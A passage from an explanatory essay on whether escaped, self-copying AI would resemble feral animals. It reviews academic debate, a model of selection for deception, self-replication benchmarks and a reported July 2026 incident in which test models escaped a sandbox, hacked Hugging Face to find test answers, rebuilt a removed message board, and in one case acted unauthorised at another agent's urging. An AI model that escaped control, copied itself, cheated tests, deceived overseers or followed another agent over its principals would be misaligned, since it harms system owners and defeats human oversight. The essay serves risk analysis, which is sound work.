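They therefore want the copying of AI to stay under central human control, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". That would be very hard to achieve, because anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published the files, and no central authority can recall the copies. The abstract also contains more modest proposals, such as restricting which systems can copy themselves and tracking variants of a model as if they were genetic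 material.

### The exchange of July 2026

Quillette published a version of Boudry's essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry then condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*.

They had argued in April that hobbyists, platforms and rival firms all influence which AI systems spread, so the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry responds that domestication nearly always involved many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced today's crops and breeds. He thinks this variety makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

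The factual question is which traits do well under all of these selectors at once, whether they are called "breeders" or an "ecosystem". Boudry's point about variety holds for traits that people disagree about, such as how chatty an AI should be, but not for traits that help an AI spread whoever is choosing, such as seeming more useful than it is or being awkward to remove.

In a separate letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest replacing the labels with measurements, so that an inspector would not have to decide whether a hobbyist counts as a breeder. They would check five properties of any AI system in use: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its instructions, memories or code persist in later versions, whether something alters them, whether some versions get rewarded over others, and whether it can reach outside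 resources such as cloud computers. Developers of powerful agents would also have to record each version's ancestry, and could release an agent only if it met set conditions. For example, the agent must not acquire cloud computing on its own or put itself into use without supervision, and it must be possible to revoke each variant.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that AI systems already deceive people, which makes it harder for the breeder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry calls this the appearance of deception. He argues that language models learn from human writing, so they produce deceitful text in situations where a person might deceive, just as they will declare love in a romance. Developers then retrain them, he says, so deceit puts a model at a disadvantage. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whatever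 its source, and that an AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, such as copying itself.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that real deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, and that a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He also argues that an evolved animal has lasting drives tied to its own survival, while an AI has a narrow target that someone gave it. These distinctions are useful, but they don't settle how much harm AI might do, since a person misled by an AI can lose money whether or not the AI had a stake in the outcome.

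Boudry's factual claim about a model's future conflicts with his earlier argument. If developers retrain models that they catch deceiving them, a model's future does depend on whether they catch it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models a case in which people keep the breeder's role by deciding how much computing power to give each AI's descendants. If they score each AI on the sum of its real ability and whatever it gains by misleading them, an AI with 7 points of ability and 3 of deception beats an honest one with 9 points of ability. Harris finds that under such scoring, evolution favours both ability and deception. He suggests scoring AI on well-defined computing tasks instead of human impressions.

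The model assumes that deception is advantageous, so it can't show that this is true in practice. But it does show that people can breed a trait they don't want if they can't see it clearly, even if no AI goes feral.

Müller and colleagues also say that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an AI fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, yet a million uses would cause about 100 disasters. Boudry replies that breeders knew nothing about genetics and always chose animals by their outward traits. That's true, but a hidden fault in a widely used AI is present in every copy, so it can harm far more people than one bad-tempered puppy.

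Boudry thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will escape at some point, and agrees that it would probably be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with "docile, well-aligned AIs" hunting the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that only an AI that improved itself extremely fast could win before anyone responded.

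The history of computer viruses is weaker evidence than it seems. Boudry and Friederich themselves note in their paper that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so defenders have mostly been keeping up with human programmers. Boudry mentions viruses that alter their own code, but they do so by a method a programmer wrote. His plan also needs tame AI that is at least roughly as capable as the feral kind and still obeys people. The trio doubt that people can keep control of such AI, so the plan assumes the point in dispute.

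Boudry and Müller and colleagues also disagree about how soon any of this could happen. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, but concede that this is not yet a result of evolution. The two sides also dispute the meaning of an analogy, though no conclusion about AI depends on it. In April, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for an immensely long time, a history that AI lacks. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that people knew the routes to a new pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them better.

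In their reply, they also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answers that precaution also does harm, and blames it for extra deaths from air pollution where countries gave up nuclear power. The two sides disagree about how much benefit to give up to avoid a catastrophe of unknown probability, so better facts or definitions would only partly resolve the dispute. Both already support the most direct measure, a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

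### AI that directs its own change

Both scenarios may leave out a third possibility. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI able to improve itself would plan its own changes, rather than being bred by people or shaped by blind selection. They question why a superintelligent AI would rely on selection, which is slow and wasteful, when it could design its successors directly. If they are right, an AI that escaped human control might never become feral in the evolutionary sense, though it could still be dangerous.

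*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls this third process agent-directed evolution and compares it mathematically with Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit fixed behaviour and the better-suited ones multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, they also pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, each individual decides how many variants of itself to produce, tests them and keeps the best. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest.

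Fast adaptation can still go in the wrong direction. In the model, the members of a lineage choose between two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a share f of the members choose it, the lineage loses growth, compared with the best possible choice, at a rate of

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

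The loss is zero when f equals p. If p is 0.8, the lineage does best when 80 per cent of its members choose the first action. The other 20 per cent keep it from dying out when the second action succeeds. If the AI compares its variants using a test that wrongly scores 60 per cent highest, it moves to 60 per cent and stays there, and its lineage grows about 9 per cent less per generation than it could. Testing more variants only gets it to the wrong answer sooner, while its test scores keep improving. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection, which acts on real results, can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

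Selection can therefore continue even when AI designs its own changes. Harris reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI evolution as a branching tree, in which each program designs successors that may look nothing like it. An AI's long-term success depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants. Fitness need not rise in this model, since a line of programs could keep designing worse ones. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanged copies, the population's fitness approaches the highest level that any line can reach. Harris leaves out communication between AIs and their responses to human behaviour, both of which could matter a great deal.

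Boudry and Friederich say that intelligence can guide evolution by designing the variants and by choosing which ones survive, and that the choosing matters more. A self-improving AI would certainly design variants, but it would choose the survivors only if it controlled which systems got computing power. A single AI with no rivals might have that control. If many self-improving AIs competed for the same computers, the designs best at getting and keeping computing power would become the most common, even if each AI planned its own successors carefully.

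## How closely escaped AI would resemble feral animals

Nobody has yet found a population of AI systems living without human management. To form one, AI systems would have to escape, copy themselves, obtain computing power without a human providing it, pass on differences to their copies and survive attempts to remove them. By late 2026, models had escaped from tests and, under test conditions, had copied themselves and run on machines they had taken over. There is hardly any evidence on whether they could pass on differences or survive removal attempts.

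### What a feral AI would need

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes no copying of the main model, which apparently kept running on the company's own computers, where staff could stop it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a misunderstanding with an outside partner left a test environment connected to the internet. The OpenAI case resembles an animal breaking through a fence and the Anthropic case an animal leaving through an open gate, but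 neither escape founded a population.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, provides the baseline for how well AI models can copy themselves. It covers four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of the new machines. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single tries would meet it. The models failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that kept running. *RepliBench* concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

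Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in tests by the group Palisade Research, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within 12 months. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had given them deliberately weak targets. The 81 per cent doesn't measure strict self-copying because, according to The Slop's *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, Anthropic's weights are not public, so its model installed a published one, Qwen. A Qwen model succeeded in copying itself a third of the time. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* adds that in one run it left working copies in Canada, Finland and India, which would complicate any attempt to shut them all down.

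In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a program that ran its AI model on the machines it took over, so nobody had to supply it with computing power. On a sealed network of 33 vulnerable machines, it spread to an average of about 20 in a week and copied itself for up to seven generations.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices. In a simulated network, GLM-5.2, a fairly large published model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models could catch up by the end of 2026, and that a population of them might then double within days, with no central off switch.

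The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the limits of these experiments. The simulated devices required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. When the team split a model across 15 real TV boxes, the model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that the team engineered the experiment to succeed. The objection is fair, but a test with easy targets can still show which steps a model can perform.

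In all these copying tests, people told the models to spread, but in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the job of keeping an online service running, without telling them to copy anything. More than half showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the job needed. Ability didn't predict this tendency. In one task, two models copied successfully every time, but one made too many copies in all ten trials and the other in none. But the job called for some extra copies, and the models made them inside a system they had permission to run, so this is closer to overstocking a pasture than to an animal escaping from one.

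The evidence on inheritance is much thinner. Nolan reports that when small models in Zhou and Freeman's experiments left notes for later copies, success at a set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The later copies inherited learning, but the rise could have come from better instructions accumulating. None of these tests showed variants that spread well displacing those that spread badly.

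None of them tested a spreading AI against people who were trying hard to remove it, either. Guan's team deliberately gave their program no means of hiding. The formula for feral pigs at least shows how fast defenders would have to work. If copies double every three days, they multiply fivefold in a week, so a weekly clean-up must remove more than 80 per cent of them to reduce the population. A monthly clean-up would have to remove 99.9 per cent, unless the copies had already run out of vulnerable machines.

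### Feral stock, wild invaders and AI compared

| | Feral animals | Wild invaders | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed traits | Bred traits on top of wild instincts | None | Trained traits, no wild ancestor |
| Dependence on people | None in goats, heavy in most dogs | Usually little | Needs people's machines and electricity |
| Deliberate release | Common | Common | Possible for anyone with a published model |
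| Exchange with managed relatives | By mating | None | By copying code, notes or whole models |
| Human defenders | Owners, admirers, sometimes the law | Few | Probably few, but many people defend open publication |
| Removing the last ones | Very expensive | Very expensive | Cheap on well-run machines, perhaps impossible elsewhere |

Escaped AI would resemble feral animals in having traits that people gave it. But domestication often weakens the abilities an animal needs in the wild, as it did in silkworms and farmed salmon. AI developers are strengthening the abilities an escaped system would need, such as writing code and operating other computers, because customers want them. A model from 2025 that couldn't keep its copies running was somewhat like a silkworm. Later models are less like one, and developers didn't have to train them specifically to survive outside human control.

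Published weights are the closest parallel to deliberate release. A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, so publishing weights is more like selling breeding stock than opening a cage. But developers can't recall published weights, and anyone can use them to start a new population after defenders have cleared the old one, as fishermen did with goats in the Galápagos. Experts told Live Science that they worry more about criminals using AI to break into computers than about AI spreading by itself. Criminals would want to keep such programs running because they benefit from them, just as some American hunters want to keep feral pigs around.

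Escaped AI would probably benefit more from exchange with its managed relatives than animals do. When a wild salmon mates with a farm fish, their offspring inherit harmful genes along with the rest. An escaped AI system could copy only a useful piece of code, or replace its whole model with a better one a company had just published.

Few people are likely to campaign to protect a program that has taken over their television. The political dispute would more likely be about whether to restrict the supply of published models, because restrictions would take them away from defenders as well as attackers. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI for every defender.

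The last copies of an escaped AI could be much cheaper to find than the last goats on Santiago. Once defenders have one copy, they can search for the same file on millions of machines at once, but only on machines that somebody maintains. An old TV box may never get a security update, and a copy on a disconnected disk can sit unnoticed for years, like a dormant seed in soil.

### Does breeding leave control untouched?

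People's choices about which animals to breed have affected how easy the animals are to control, contrary to the view of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whom Boudry quotes, that livestock breeders left controllability untouched. People selected many animals directly for docility. Large litters make feral pigs harder to control, and hunters' preference for boar-like pigs spread hybrids that are probably hardier. When Warwick Kerr chose African bees for their honey, he also got their aggression, which breeding hadn't created but which made the bees harder to manage.

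This correction supports the trio's wider argument because it shows that people can lose some control by selecting for something else. In a possible example from OpenAI's account, training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests. The agents also rarely gave up, a trait that developers want but that here led them to break into other people's computers. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the break-in, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

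But breeding can also make an animal helpless without its keeper, as it has with silkworms, so its effect on control depends on which other traits it produces. Control also depends on handling. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public product. Brazil's beekeepers similarly made a defensive bee manageable, largely by changing how they kept it.

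### Does incomplete removal breed evasion?

The trio's second claim is that any imperfect attempt at control selects for the ability to escape it. Feral animals do become harder to catch. Goats on Isabela hid from helicopters, and pigs on Santiago avoided poisoned meat. But those animals had learned from experience, or were the cautious ones left after the bold ones died. Neither explanation requires caution to be inherited, and the two-year campaign on Isabela was too short for goats to evolve much.

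Populations can evolve inherited resistance, as bacteria have to antibiotics and Australia's rabbits did to the myxoma virus in the decades after scientists released it in 1950. In both cases people used the same kind of attack for many generations. The island campaigns that succeeded were mostly fast and used several methods, which gave the animals little time to evolve ways to evade them.

Removal favours whatever people fail to notice or don't bother to kill, so it doesn't always favour the traits that defenders fear. In Puerto Rico, residents probably destroyed the most aggressive bee colonies, and the bees became gentle. Among escaped AI systems, removal might favour copies that use little computing power and do little damage, but these would also be harder to find.

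The distinction between learning and inheritance matters less for AI. When hunters shot a wary goat, most of what it had learned died with it, whereas an AI system can write down its lessons for the next copy. AI can also become evasive without evolving. In early July, OpenAI's staff removed a message board that agents had improvised, before realising its significance. Within days, agents had built another. This didn't require a new variant, because the model could solve the same problem again.

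### Where the likeness fails

Because an AI system can be copied exactly, one copy can found a population with no mate and no inbreeding. The last copy could also reproduce alone, unlike the last mink in eastern England. But identical copies share every weakness, so a single fix may work against all of them. Even so, copies don't always act alike. In the July incident, some agents read what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join in. They may have differed by chance or because of what each had read, in which case selection would have no inherited difference to build on.

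Skills also spread differently among AI agents than among feral animals. A goat that has learned to fear helicopters can teach only the animals around it, and a useful gene takes generations to become common. OpenAI's agents posted their discoveries where others could use them, and agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the methods.

Agents can also plan far better than any goat, but planning can go wrong. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, and they gained nothing.

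Some feral animals live on uninhabited islands, but every machine that escaped AI could use has an owner who can switch it off. In a discussion of his essays, Boudry agreed with a reader who argued that a self-improving feral AI would have to steal so much computing power that it could hardly hide. This argument is strong for training advanced models, which takes enormous resources, but weaker for a small model that only has to keep running on neglected devices. AI could never go feral under the narrow definition of Lord and colleagues, which excludes even barn cats, but it could under the older test of who controls breeding.

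Finally, defenders also have AI. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running. Boudry's plan to use tame AI against feral AI has a loose precedent in hunters' long use of dogs against feral pigs. But feral AI could persuade the AI hunting it to stop, which a pig can't do to a dog. In July, one agent held back from an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. AI guards would need much better judgement about whose instructions to follow.

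### When malware or a wild invader is the better comparison

For today's AI systems, malware is a closer match than any animal. In the copying tests, people launched programs that spread between badly protected machines, and owners could stop them by securing those machines. Malware's record is also a better guide to the likely damage. Boudry is reassured that decades of computer viruses have caused no true catastrophe, but Guan and colleagues point out that one attack in 2017, NotPetya, cost more than $10 billion worldwide. They add that repairing a few known flaws stops an ordinary worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks, but may work less well against an AI-driven worm because it can look for a different flaw in each machine.

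The feral comparison becomes more useful if escaped systems start passing changes on to their copies while companies keep improving and publishing related models. Malware has no such managed relatives. An invasive wild species would be a better comparison for programs that evolved from simple self-copying code, as in the Tierra experiment, because nobody would have trained them to be useful or obedient. It might also fit the distant descendants of an escaped model, if selection had removed most of what the developers put in.
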